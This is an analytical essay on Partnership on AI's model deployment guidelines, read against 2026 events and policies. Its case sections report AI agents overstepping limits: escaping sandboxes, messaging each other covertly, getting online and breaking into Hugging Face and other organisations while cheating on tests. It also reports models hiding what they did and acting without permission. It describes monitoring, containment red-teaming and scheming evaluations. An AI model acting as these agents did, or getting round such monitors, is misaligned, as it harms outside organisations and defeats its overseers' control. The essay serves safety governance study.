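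David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he left in 2026, criticises the company for relying on learning from use. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his essay in *The Atlantic*, in which he argues that OpenAI fixes problems only after they emerge, with far less redundancy than nuclear engineers or the aviation industry would accept. PAI's guideline partly meets this objection by putting forecasts and small-scale tests before any release. But learning from use works only when the failures are small enough to recover from, and PAI offers no way to tell in advance whether they will be. Small versions may also be poor guides to large ones if new abilities appear with scale, and updating the forecast at every step helps only when the steps are short.

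### The pre-systems card

The pre-systems card is a plan that the provider writes before research begins and updates during development. It covers quality management, training data, model testing, safety evaluations, responsible AI practices and the development team. A system card describes tests the provider has already run. A reader with both documents could check whether the provider dropped any planned tests, much as a medical journal can compare a trial's results with its registered plan.

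For that comparison, someone outside the company needs a dated copy of the original card. Partnership on AI describes this guideline as disclosure, but the baseline practices call for sharing the card only with regulators, "where required". Sharing it with independent experts is a recommended practice, and PAI does not mention publishing it. A provider could therefore meet the minimum with an internal document that it rewrites whenever the plan changes. To show that it had done more, it could give an outside body the first version and keep every later one.

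"Where required" also makes the practice depend on the law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its safety and security practices fit California's frontier AI act and the European Union's code of practice. Providers have duties under those rules that did not exist when PAI wrote the guideline, but a duty to publish or file some safety documents may not require them to file a plan before research starts.

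### Safety cases

The recommended practices for the card include a written safety case that explains why the model is safe enough to develop. PAI gives no method or format for it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note their history in safety-critical industries. PAI's version applies earlier, to the decision whether to build the system at all. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers both decisions, and counts design, training, fine-tuning and the application of safeguards as development.

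A developer can support a safety case for deployment with tests of the finished model, but a case made before training has to rely on earlier models, small training runs, and the strength of the systems that will contain and monitor the new model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how staff could use a safety case that evolves throughout development. For example, an engineering team deciding whether to fine-tune a model to refuse requests about stealing money from a bank could check whether the argument for safety depends on such refusals.

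In 2026 OpenAI came close to requiring PAI's recommended practice in its own work. In late September it paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

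Under the guidelines, a training team should cover alignment, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For alignment, the team removes flawed tasks from the training data and penalises models that earn rewards by cheating. It also hides the model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that training does not teach the model to disguise what it is doing. For containment, the team hardens the isolated environment where the model runs, and looks for gaps by using checkpoints (saved versions) of the models in training to attack it. For monitoring, the team sets up live detection with alerts that reach a person on call and can pause the run.

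OpenAI's organisational rules go further than anything PAI proposed. Another member of the team writes a dissent report looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then decide whether the run goes ahead, and any one of them can veto it, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the training pauses automatically.

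| | PAI's pre-systems card and safety case | OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before research begins, with later updates | Before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues |
| Subject | Data, testing, safety evaluations, responsible AI practices and team; why the model is safe enough to develop | Alignment, containment and monitoring during training |
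| Internal challenge | None specified | Dissent report, with a reply from the training team |
| Who can stop the work | Not specified | Each senior reviewer |
| Readers outside the team | Regulators where required; independent experts as a recommended practice | Internal oversight bodies and auditors |

PAI's card covers more of the work than OpenAI's guidelines, which are more specific about who can stop it. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI's guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to internal or external deployment. Every reviewer with a veto is a senior employee of the company that wants to train the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would ideally add the board and technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. He praises OpenAI's list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case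 for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because he worries that arguments that enumerate risks are weak against any risk they omit.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had put its proposals into practice, introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal deployment and again before external deployment. Its leaders later proposed a similar rule for the whole industry, under which companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that they did not say how anyone would enforce this.

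### External evaluation

Providers test their own models first, and PAI wants the results to affect the release. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to ship GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear example. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal*, in remarks quoted by thezvi, that the model had regressed: it was less honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Neither fault is on PAI's list of things to test for, though both would fit under "novel risks".

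External evaluation is a check on tests of this kind. As on the Advanced list, outside researchers and auditors examine the model before deployment, and under guideline 7 the provider changes its plans in response to their findings. Partnership on AI also wants the evaluators to have "sufficient" access, computing resources and time. A good record would include the contract, the dates, the model versions the evaluators received and a report in their own words. Without those details, readers can't tell whether outsiders tested the final version for two months or an early one for a weekend.

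In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge, because each evaluator gets access to selected resources based on its project's needs. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

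Apollo's assignment goes well beyond what PAI described. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims about "subversion", meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions:

- training did not give the model an incentive for subversion;
- strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

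An evaluator with access only to a finished model could investigate the second claim and perhaps the fourth. Checking the first requires training records, and checking the third requires logs of how the company has used its models. PAI's guideline, which covers testing "prior to deployment", does not guarantee access to either.

The terms on which Apollo can publish are also more exact than PAI's. PAI lets a provider withhold findings from external evaluations if the provider judges that sharing them "carries sufficient risk of harm". OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo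 can report the refusal.

Those conversations depend on employees being willing to talk. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that OpenAI's dismissal of all three has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. This is their side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. Even so, formal rights of access are less useful if staff do not know what they may safely discuss with outsiders.

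There is already some evidence that outside access is useful. Singh writes in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that in October 2026 METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

### Red teaming

PAI wants staff and outsiders to attack the model throughout development and to test the provider's planned safeguards. The outsiders should include subject experts and people the model may affect. A useful record would include what each team tried, which version it tested, the results, the provider's fixes and any retests.

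The provider chooses the outsiders, and PAI lets it decide what counts as "adequate independence". A team that hopes for another contract has a reason to be agreeable. The provider could give it a reason to be thorough by paying for each serious flaw it finds, as in the bug bounties PAI recommends under its security guideline. PAI also wants the provider to include findings in its public reporting "responsibly", which in practice lets the provider decide how much detail to release.

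PAI mostly thought of red teaming as a person trying to get harmful behaviour out of a model. In 2026 OpenAI also began having teams of its strongest models attack the environments that are supposed to contain them. The models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries and communicate with agents OpenAI has isolated them from. A provider could fit this under PAI's wording, which includes tests of planned safeguards, but the wording wouldn't prompt a provider to do it. After the Hugging Face break-in, an agent's red-teaming record would be incomplete if it covered only harmful answers to users.

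### The "key ingredient list"

Under guideline 9, the provider publishes a "key ingredient list", which "can include" the computing power used in training, the number of parameters, the architecture, the approach to training data and model documentation. The provider also discloses the model's performance, intended and foreseeable uses, and limitations, along with the methods and results of its evaluations. Because the report is public, readers can check which ingredients are missing.

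"Can include" means that a provider could leave out any item and still claim to have published a list. PAI also makes an exception for "cases where sharing findings carries sufficient risk of harm", but does not define "sufficient" or say who might be harmed. In a document about safety, "harm" most naturally means harm to the public, but a provider could argue that it also covers commercial harm. A provider would have a stronger claim to the exception if it named each item it had withheld and the kind of harm it feared.

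The exception seems to be attached to the wrong practice. A detailed account of how a model helped someone plan a biological attack could do real damage, while a parameter count is much less likely to. Yet the exception covers the ingredients and not the evaluation results, even though the word "findings" fits results better. A separate exception covers the findings of external evaluators, but no explicit exception covers a provider's own dangerous results. Nobody would want a provider to publish those in full, so it makes sense to apply the exception to any dangerous detail and still disclose that the test took place.

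Partnership on AI's list for openly released Specialized models has no such exception and includes documentation of datasets among the ingredients. Readers may therefore learn more about a music generator's training data than about a Frontier model's. This difference is easy to defend for dangerous material but harder to defend for a general description of the training data.

One of the recommended practices also weakens the baseline. PAI suggests that providers begin by disclosing the information that users rely on to judge capabilities and risks, then disclose more as they gain experience. A company could cite this to justify a short first report, although recommended practices are supposed to go beyond the baseline.

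Outsiders cannot always check the figures a provider publishes. In late 2026 OpenAI released a history of its models' scores on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. InfoCom reports that the scores come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories. To make such scores verifiable, the provider would need to publish the test text and the method, or let an auditor run the test.

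### Safeguards on access

Partnership on AI asks a Restricted provider to build safety features into the model and its interfaces, publish terms of use and explain how it enforces them. It also asks the provider to use the controls an API allows, such as verifying customers' identity or eligibility, and to keep checking whether they work. One check is for *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

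The public terms of use show only that the provider has rules. Dated results from jailbreak tests and counts of refused applications and closed accounts would be better evidence. "Appropriate" verification could mean an email address or proof of a registered business. A sensible provider would require stronger verification before giving access to its strongest cyber or biological capabilities, but PAI does not link the strength of the check to the danger.

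The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that PAI names as a resource for evaluations, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun trying to close this gap. They are documenting their safeguards in a structured way, modeled on safety cases, and estimating how much risk remains with all the safeguards in place. The estimate matters because a filter that stops most attacks may be good enough for one danger and far too weak for another.

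UK AISI describes how such documentation could be used after release. If someone posts a jailbreak on social media, the response team could check whether the safety case that the developer wrote when it released the system already allowed for a jailbreak of this kind. If it did, the existing safeguards might be enough. Otherwise, they would need improvement. A provider that had only followed PAI's baseline practice would know to review its controls, but it would have no earlier reasoning to check them against.

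### Monitoring

Guideline 12 asks the provider to monitor the model once it is in use, checking its performance and fairness and looking for misuse, unintended uses, and risks that arise when people combine it with other models. It also asks the provider to decide in advance how to detect problems and respond to them. An outsider could confirm from written procedures that a monitoring system exists, but would need alert logs and response times to judge whether it works. PAI sets no response time and asks only that the provider respond "appropriately".

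OpenAI's monitoring in August 2026 was much more specific. Help Net Security describes classifiers that examine the model's internal activity at every *token*, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

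OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it monitors, which helps explain why general wording such as PAI's is attractive to providers. Many companies could not have monitored every token in 2023, but any company could have met a requirement to have "ongoing monitoring procedures".

OpenAI applied its time limits to training, evaluation and, for Astra, any use of the model involving tools. PAI's monitoring guideline, by contrast, covers deployed models, so it would not have covered an agent that escaped during training. But it includes fairness and performance, which a system that looks for break-ins and data theft would not measure. By November OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings. A provider with similar monitoring would still need to add regular studies of how the model treats different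 groups of users to satisfy PAI's guideline.

### Incident reporting

A provider follows guideline 13 by giving outsiders a secure way to report safety incidents and letting its own teams report them too. It also notifies "appropriate" regulators and partners of critical incidents, using "established criteria". PAI does not define a safety incident or say who establishes the criteria. The best record would be an incident register showing when the provider learned of each event, how serious it judged the event to be and whom it told. PAI lists contributing anonymised data to shared databases, where researchers could look for patterns across companies, as a recommended practice.

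The events of 2026 exposed a gap in the list of people to notify. Hugging Face was involved as the victim of an attack by another company's agents, not as a regulator or a customer with a safety complaint. OpenAI later informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Singh. A provider would do better to add anyone the incident affects to the list than to call all of them "partners" to make PAI's guideline fit. OpenAI's September guidelines do this, 卜 reports, and also provide for publishing the findings of investigations into serious incidents.

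The definition of an incident is also open to dispute. thezvi argues that a model's attempt to do something misaligned should count even if a safeguard prevents it or the model abandons it. Aviation authorities similarly collect reports of near misses, because the next failure may not be stopped in time. A provider that counts only completed harm could have an empty register even if its safeguards were stopping an attempt every day.

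PAI also makes internal reporting a baseline practice, but does not mention protection from retaliation. The letter from Korbak and colleagues is relevant here too, because a company's reporting channel can look complete and still receive few reports if employees fear the consequences.

### Restricting, suspending and retiring a model

Under guideline 14, a provider writes down when it would limit a model to fewer uses (*restrict*), stop all use while it fixes a problem (*suspend*) or take the model out of service for good (*retire*). The record is the policy, dated before the event, with a note of each time the provider applied it. PAI leaves the criteria to the provider and doesn't suggest any, such as a number of serious incidents.

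OpenAI's work with its long-running model in July 2026 shows the difference between suspending and restricting. OpenAI paused access when the new failures appeared, which in PAI's terms suspended the model. It then built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's behaviour on long tasks, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control over the model and a clearer view of what it was doing. After making these changes, it restored limited access, which moved the model from suspended to restricted. But the episode involved OpenAI's own staff, so it does not show how the company would treat paying customers.

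Suspending a model is harder when it has customers, because their products may stop working. PAI asks providers to notify partners of significant incidents, but under this guideline it does not mention notice periods or a replacement model. A hospital whose software depends on the API would want to know in advance how much notice it would get and whether a replacement would be available. The provider also stands to lose revenue, which is a good reason to set the criteria for suspension in advance.

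All three options work only if the provider can stop the model. Robinson cites a Tom's Hardware report of an AI "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent. PAI does not suggest that providers test whether they can suspend a model, though a drill would be easy to add to the policy. A retired model can still be stolen as long as its weights exist, so PAI recommends that providers keep watching for leaks.

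Guideline 15, the last for this stage, is much weaker. Its baseline practice is to take part in joint work on standards for reporting usage and policy violations, which a provider could do just by attending meetings. Publishing such a report is only a recommended practice. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to do so by early 2027. If it works on reporting standards, membership could satisfy PAI's baseline practice before any member has published figures on usage or violations.

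### Societal impact

Under several of the societal guidelines, providers do more for users than for other people. For example, the baseline practice in Guideline 19 is to give application developers, consumers and other direct users a way to send feedback, while gathering the views of people whom the system affects indirectly is a recommended practice. With a medical system, the baseline covers the doctor but may not cover the patient. The human rights guideline has a similar split, since the provider assesses the impacts before deployment but need not publish its findings.

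The baseline practices in the guideline on synthetic content include notices and embedded signals on synthetic media that may simulate people, objects or events and that an average person could not recognize as synthetic. Solutions for identifying synthetic text appear only among the recommended practices, so the baseline practices may change very little for a Frontier model that mainly writes text and code.

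Guideline 22, on severe labour market risks, applies only to Frontier models. The provider consults experts and affected communities, sets a threshold for risks "sufficiently severe to warrant disclosure", assesses the likely effects of its model and reviews the threshold as the technology changes. For example, a provider might decide to disclose whenever a model can perform half the paid tasks of an occupation with more than 100,000 workers in one country. It could test the model on samples of that work and publish the results. Another provider might disclose when it expects its model to raise unemployment by a set amount, which is closer to what people fear but much harder to predict.

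Both providers would be following the guideline, and either could set a threshold that its model was unlikely to reach. To show good faith, a provider would need to publish the threshold before the assessment, along with the names of the people it consulted and its reasons for rejecting their advice. PAI's wording is unclear about whether providers should disclose results below the threshold. The threshold determines when disclosure is due, but another baseline practice is to share findings and methods, with no exception for mild results. Publishing the assessment either way is safer, because readers cannot judge whether a risk falls below the threshold without seeing how the provider measured it.

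Workers have little part in this process. In the baseline practices, PAI names "affected communities", which could include trade unions, but it mentions worker organisations only in a recommended practice on collaboration. A provider that sells automation may also be less willing to name the jobs its customers might cut than to announce how much work its model can do.

Limiting the guideline to Frontier models is hard to justify. A model's effect on employment depends not only on its abilities but also on its price, reliability and how many firms adopt it. A cheap model a year behind the most capable models could displace more workers than an expensive one that few companies can afford, but its provider would be given the Advanced list, which omits this guideline.

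## Models used only inside the developer

A Frontier provider that chooses Closed instead of Restricted release has eight guidelines to follow rather than 22. The eight include those on research and testing and two of the societal guidelines, but none for the period when the model is in use.

### The Frontier and Closed list

Partnership on AI has published this list twice, on its website and as one of its November 2024 checklists. The headings are almost identical, but the text differs under six of the eight.

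| Guideline | Main baseline practice on the website | What changes in the 2024 checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for novel or emerging risks | Run evaluations and experiments to find signs of new risks | Adds risks from putting the model into unexpected environments |
| Practise responsible iteration | Start small, test, and deal with risks at each step | Adds forecasts before development and a limited trial before full deployment |
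| Assess security vulnerabilities | None on security; the text is that of the pre-systems card | Apply cybersecurity standards from the start, and test for leaks and manipulation |
| Establish risk management structures | Set up oversight that defines, among other things, when not to release a model | Nothing |
| Evaluate the model internally | Have a cross-disciplinary team test the model | Nothing |
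| Undertake red teaming | Attack the model repeatedly during development | Makes outside experts part of the baseline, and adds disclosure of findings |
| Source labour responsibly | Pay data workers above the local living wage | Adds recommended practices only |
| Measure environmental impacts | Measure costs and monitor the effects of development | Adds reporting, and extends it to deployment |

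The checklist leaves out 14 of the guidelines for Frontier and Restricted. Some would be pointless here, such as downstream documentation, because the provider has no outside developers to write it for. Leaving out external evaluation, monitoring, incident reporting and decommissioning matters more, because these guidelines address problems that can occur wherever a model runs.

The Closed list also lacks the guideline on restricting unsafe uses, which on the Restricted list includes checking who the users are. A Closed provider could give every employee the same access to its most capable model, for any purpose, and still follow every guideline on the Closed list.

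### Errors and conflicting definitions

The website puts the pre-systems card text under the security heading. A Frontier provider that reads only the website is therefore told to write a plan before research begins, but finds no security practices. This is almost certainly a mistake, because PAI includes security for Advanced models on Closed release. The most likely explanation is that someone deleted the text of one guideline and the heading of the next, in which case PAI meant the list to have nine guidelines.

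In the checklist, Partnership on AI put the security practices back but left out the pre-systems card, without explaining why. The card is arguably most useful for a Closed model, because the public may never see a system card for it. A careful provider would combine the two texts and follow all nine guidelines.

The checklist's first page gives the release type as "Closed Development", but the description inside is mistakenly the one for Restricted release, with a controlled API and limits on use. PAI seems to have copied much of the rest from the Restricted list too. For example, it recommends that a Closed provider give environmental measurement tools to application developers who build on the model, although a Closed model should have no such developers. In both texts, PAI also tells the provider to include its test results in public reporting "per guidance below", but neither has a guideline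 on public reporting.

PAI's definitions of Closed release also conflict. On the website, a Closed model is one that an organisation develops confidentially and tests before any release. In the other two checklists, PAI says the Closed list is for "internal deployments where models are directly integrated into products without public release". PAI expected such deployments to become more common and compared them to recommender systems, which choose what people see in a feed.

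An unfinished model mostly affects the people testing it, while a recommender system affects everyone who uses the product, even though they can't access the model. Leaving out guidelines on monitoring, feedback and human rights is therefore much harder to defend for the recommender. If customers can type requests into the product, they are using the model through a proprietary interface, so the provider should follow the Restricted list.

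Neither definition mentions a developer that uses a model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments. The website's question would classify such a model as Closed, because only staff have access. But the website may assign it too low a model type, because PAI's question about real-world actions covers only actions through "released interfaces or applications". An unreleased model can't meet that condition, however many commands it executes inside the company. Unless the model meets one of the other Frontier conditions, it counts as Advanced and its developer gets five guidelines.

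### Does risk grow with outside access?

The list is short because PAI assumes that a model needs more safeguards as it becomes more widely available. This is sensible for misuse, since fraud and disinformation usually require someone to use the model for that purpose, and a company knows its employees better than it knows millions of customers.

But the premise holds only if a model can't cause harm except through someone with access to it. A model that can run commands and reach a network can affect people who have never used it. The developer may also have switched off safeguards to measure the model's full abilities, so an internal model can be more dangerous than the version customers get.

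Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for Apollo Research, that the most advanced systems would appear first inside the companies that develop them. They wrote that these systems might have different safeguards and wider permissions than released ones, and that companies might never release some of them. They acknowledged that very little was publicly known about how companies used such systems. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much more in July 2026.

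### Three cases from July 2026

The mildest case involves a long-running OpenAI model in limited internal use, which the company paused after staff found new kinds of failure. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service, but the model followed the test's public instructions, which said to post them to a public code repository. It spent an hour finding a way round the restrictions on outside access. Other people had copied its method before OpenAI withdrew the post, but nobody suffered serious harm.

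The relevant practice is responsible iteration. In the 2024 checklist, this includes a trial in a limited setting, which OpenAI was running, but the website's Closed list includes only small-scale testing during development. PAI doesn't tell the provider in either text to monitor the trial or prepare to stop it. OpenAI says it was able to find and fix the problems because it did both. When it replayed a small set of earlier tasks with new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

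The breach of Hugging Face was far more serious. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' cyber abilities with reduced safeguards. A research model that OpenAI had never intended to release was mainly responsible for the breach. OpenAI had set the agents up to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, then broke into other companies' systems while looking for answers to the test. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among those 198.

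OpenAI was carrying out one of PAI's listed practices at the time, internal evaluation, which includes testing for dangerous abilities. PAI has no separate guideline on containing a model during such a test. The closest practice, on the Restricted list, is to prevent unauthorised access and information leaks through external evaluations, but OpenAI's evaluations were internal.

OpenAI also did not monitor these evaluations, although it already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident.

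An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, the leaders in charge did not understand why the agents' communication mattered. They had the affected service rebuilt, and evaluations resumed. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems less than a week after OpenAI opened the incident.

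PAI's guidelines on incident reporting and decommissioning would have been useful here. With an internal reporting channel, the people handling the July incident might have known about the May observations, and the on-call staff might have stopped the evaluation in June if they had had written criteria for suspension. The guidelines would not have guaranteed either result, since PAI leaves the criteria to the provider.

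External scrutiny came afterwards and was narrow. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the missed warnings in May and June. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, also helped OpenAI validate its own account.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations in all. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had left the connection open. The models generally treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

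The incidents occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, and Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also points out that the newest of the three models stopped when it realised its target was real. However, the oldest model continued in all four of its runs after recognising that it was attacking a real system. The earliest incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found them, and neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed anything.

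Internal evaluation and red teaming were again the relevant practices, and monitoring was again missing. Anthropic had run the tests without the monitoring and filters it uses for released models. It says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and that watching the test logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner. External evaluation is less clearly the solution here, because an outside evaluator was already involved and neither company noticed the open connection. If PAI added its external evaluation guideline to the Closed list, it would also need to say who should check the test environment.

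### Can the existing guidelines cover these cases?

PAI could reply that the Closed list already covers such cases through security, red teaming and risk management. The wording gives this some support.

The security guideline calls for "comprehensive cybersecurity standards", which could reasonably include isolating test systems from the internet. But its stated purpose is to prevent the model from being leaked or accessed without authorisation, and the tests it names are for finding ways to steal or manipulate the model. At Hugging Face, other people needed protection from the model. A provider could do everything the guideline mentions without asking whether its agents could break out. The website also doesn't show these practices to a Frontier and Closed provider.

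Red teaming fits better because PAI includes tests of planned safeguards in it, and a *sandbox*, the isolated environment in which a model runs, is a safeguard. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox before the incident. The agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. Better red teaming might have found those flaws, but a provider also needs a way to notice when its tests have missed one.

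The guideline on risk management structures is the broadest. It covers rules for "responsible development", which could include when staff should report a concern and who can stop a test. OpenAI has since been clarifying both in its incident plan. But PAI specifically mentions only the decision not to release a model. A provider whose safety board met only before launches could claim to have followed this guideline even if nobody had authority over a dangerous test.

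The reply also makes the separate guidelines for monitoring, incident reporting and suspension on the Restricted list redundant, because security and risk management would already include these practices. A provider comparing the lists could fairly conclude that PAI did not expect these practices for Closed models.

OpenAI's new rule is a better starting point than extending the missing guidelines to internal models. It requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This would cover a capable unreleased agent but exempt a weak prototype without tools. Extending the missing guidelines would not be enough, because the one on monitoring covers deployed models and two of the three cases happened during tests. Applying every guideline to every small prototype would also be excessive.

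### Later proposals and laws on internal use

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use only by the organisation that develops it. This includes staff using a model for their own work, which PAI's definitions don't mention. They make five recommendations for highly advanced systems, and PAI's Closed list has only partial equivalents for three of them.

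| Apollo Research's recommendation | Nearest part of PAI's Frontier and Closed list |
|---|---|
| Extend developer frameworks to internal use, and test for scheming before that use begins | Internal evaluation, which PAI places before release |
| Decide who may use the model and on what conditions, with different levels of access | None |
| Create a board and a team to supervise internal deployment | Risk management structures |
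| Share a system card and safety documents with selected staff and government agencies before internal deployment | The pre-systems card, on the website only |
| Make emergency plans with governments | None |

A *scheming* system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developer does not share. The report concentrates on two dangers: a company losing control of a scheming system it uses for AI research, and a company accumulating power unnoticed by outsiders. The July 2026 cases were more mundane. OpenAI mainly blames agents' attempts to cheat on a test, and Anthropic found no model pursuing a goal of its own. A test for scheming might therefore have missed both problems. The recommendation on supervision is more relevant because it includes technical monitoring and human review.

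Stix and colleagues also looked at how other industries handle dangerous work before anything reaches the public. They found that rules for biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides repeatedly require risk assessment, limits on internal access and use, and disclosure of safety-critical information. These precedents weaken PAI's premise, since a laboratory that doesn't share a dangerous pathogen still has to control who handles it.

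California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, developers must also publish a framework that explains how they govern internal use and secure unreleased weights. PAI's Closed list does not require a public explanation or regular reports to a government.

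SB 53 also has limits. The public cannot read the summaries, because developers submit them confidentially and they are exempt from California's public records law. A summary is only as reliable as the assessment behind it. The Act defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Before the Hugging Face break-in, at least, a developer might have judged that such an incident would fall far below that threshold.

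The European Union finished its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to assessing systemic risks throughout a model's life, and to going ahead with development, use (including internal use) or sale only if they judge those risks acceptable. PAI asks Closed providers to decide when not to release a model, but not when to stop using it themselves. It is less clear whether the Code would cover a research model that its developer never intends to sell, because most of a provider's duties under the AI Act depend on putting a model on the EU market.

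## Releasing model weights openly

A developer that finds a fault in an internal model can stop running it, but once the developer has published the weights, other people have copies and can keep using them. In 2023 PAI suggested substitutes for the controls that providers of Advanced models lose by publishing weights, and advised providers of Frontier models not to publish theirs yet.

### What the provider loses

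In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights in August 2025. People were downloading the model more than three million times a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compared the two cases.

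A provider can publish content filters alongside its weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out. The provider also can't see who is using the model or why, except on services it hosts itself. Users can also change the model. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

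The benefits of open weights come from the same loss of control. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, notes that organisations can run open models without sending any data to the provider, and that the provider can't change or withdraw a model they depend on. A hospital with its own copy of a model, for example, wouldn't have to worry about losing access, as it might with a model behind an API. Some safety research also requires the weights, including some of UK AISI's.

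### The 2023 list for Advanced models

The Advanced list for Open release differs from the Restricted one mainly in what Partnership on AI suggests when the provider lacks a control that an API would have given it.

| What a provider can do with an API | PAI's baseline practice for Advanced and Open |
|---|---|
| Repair a safeguard after release | Test before release whether users could get round the safeguards, for example by fine-tuning |
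| Filter requests and answers | Build in safety features that users can't easily remove |
| Set terms of use and close accounts | Publish a licence that prohibits harmful applications |
| Watch how people use the model | Follow public feedback, for example in code repositories and forums |
| Restrict, suspend or retire the model | Set criteria for when to stop hosting the model or change its licence |

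Testing safeguards is a baseline practice here, but it is only recommended for Specialized models on Open release and is not on the Advanced and Restricted list. PAI doesn't define what counts as passing. If the safeguards are easy to remove, the provider should address the risk and adapt its plans, which could mean anything from cancelling the release to adding a warning to the documentation. A careful provider would respond to a failed test by judging the model on what it can do without safeguards.

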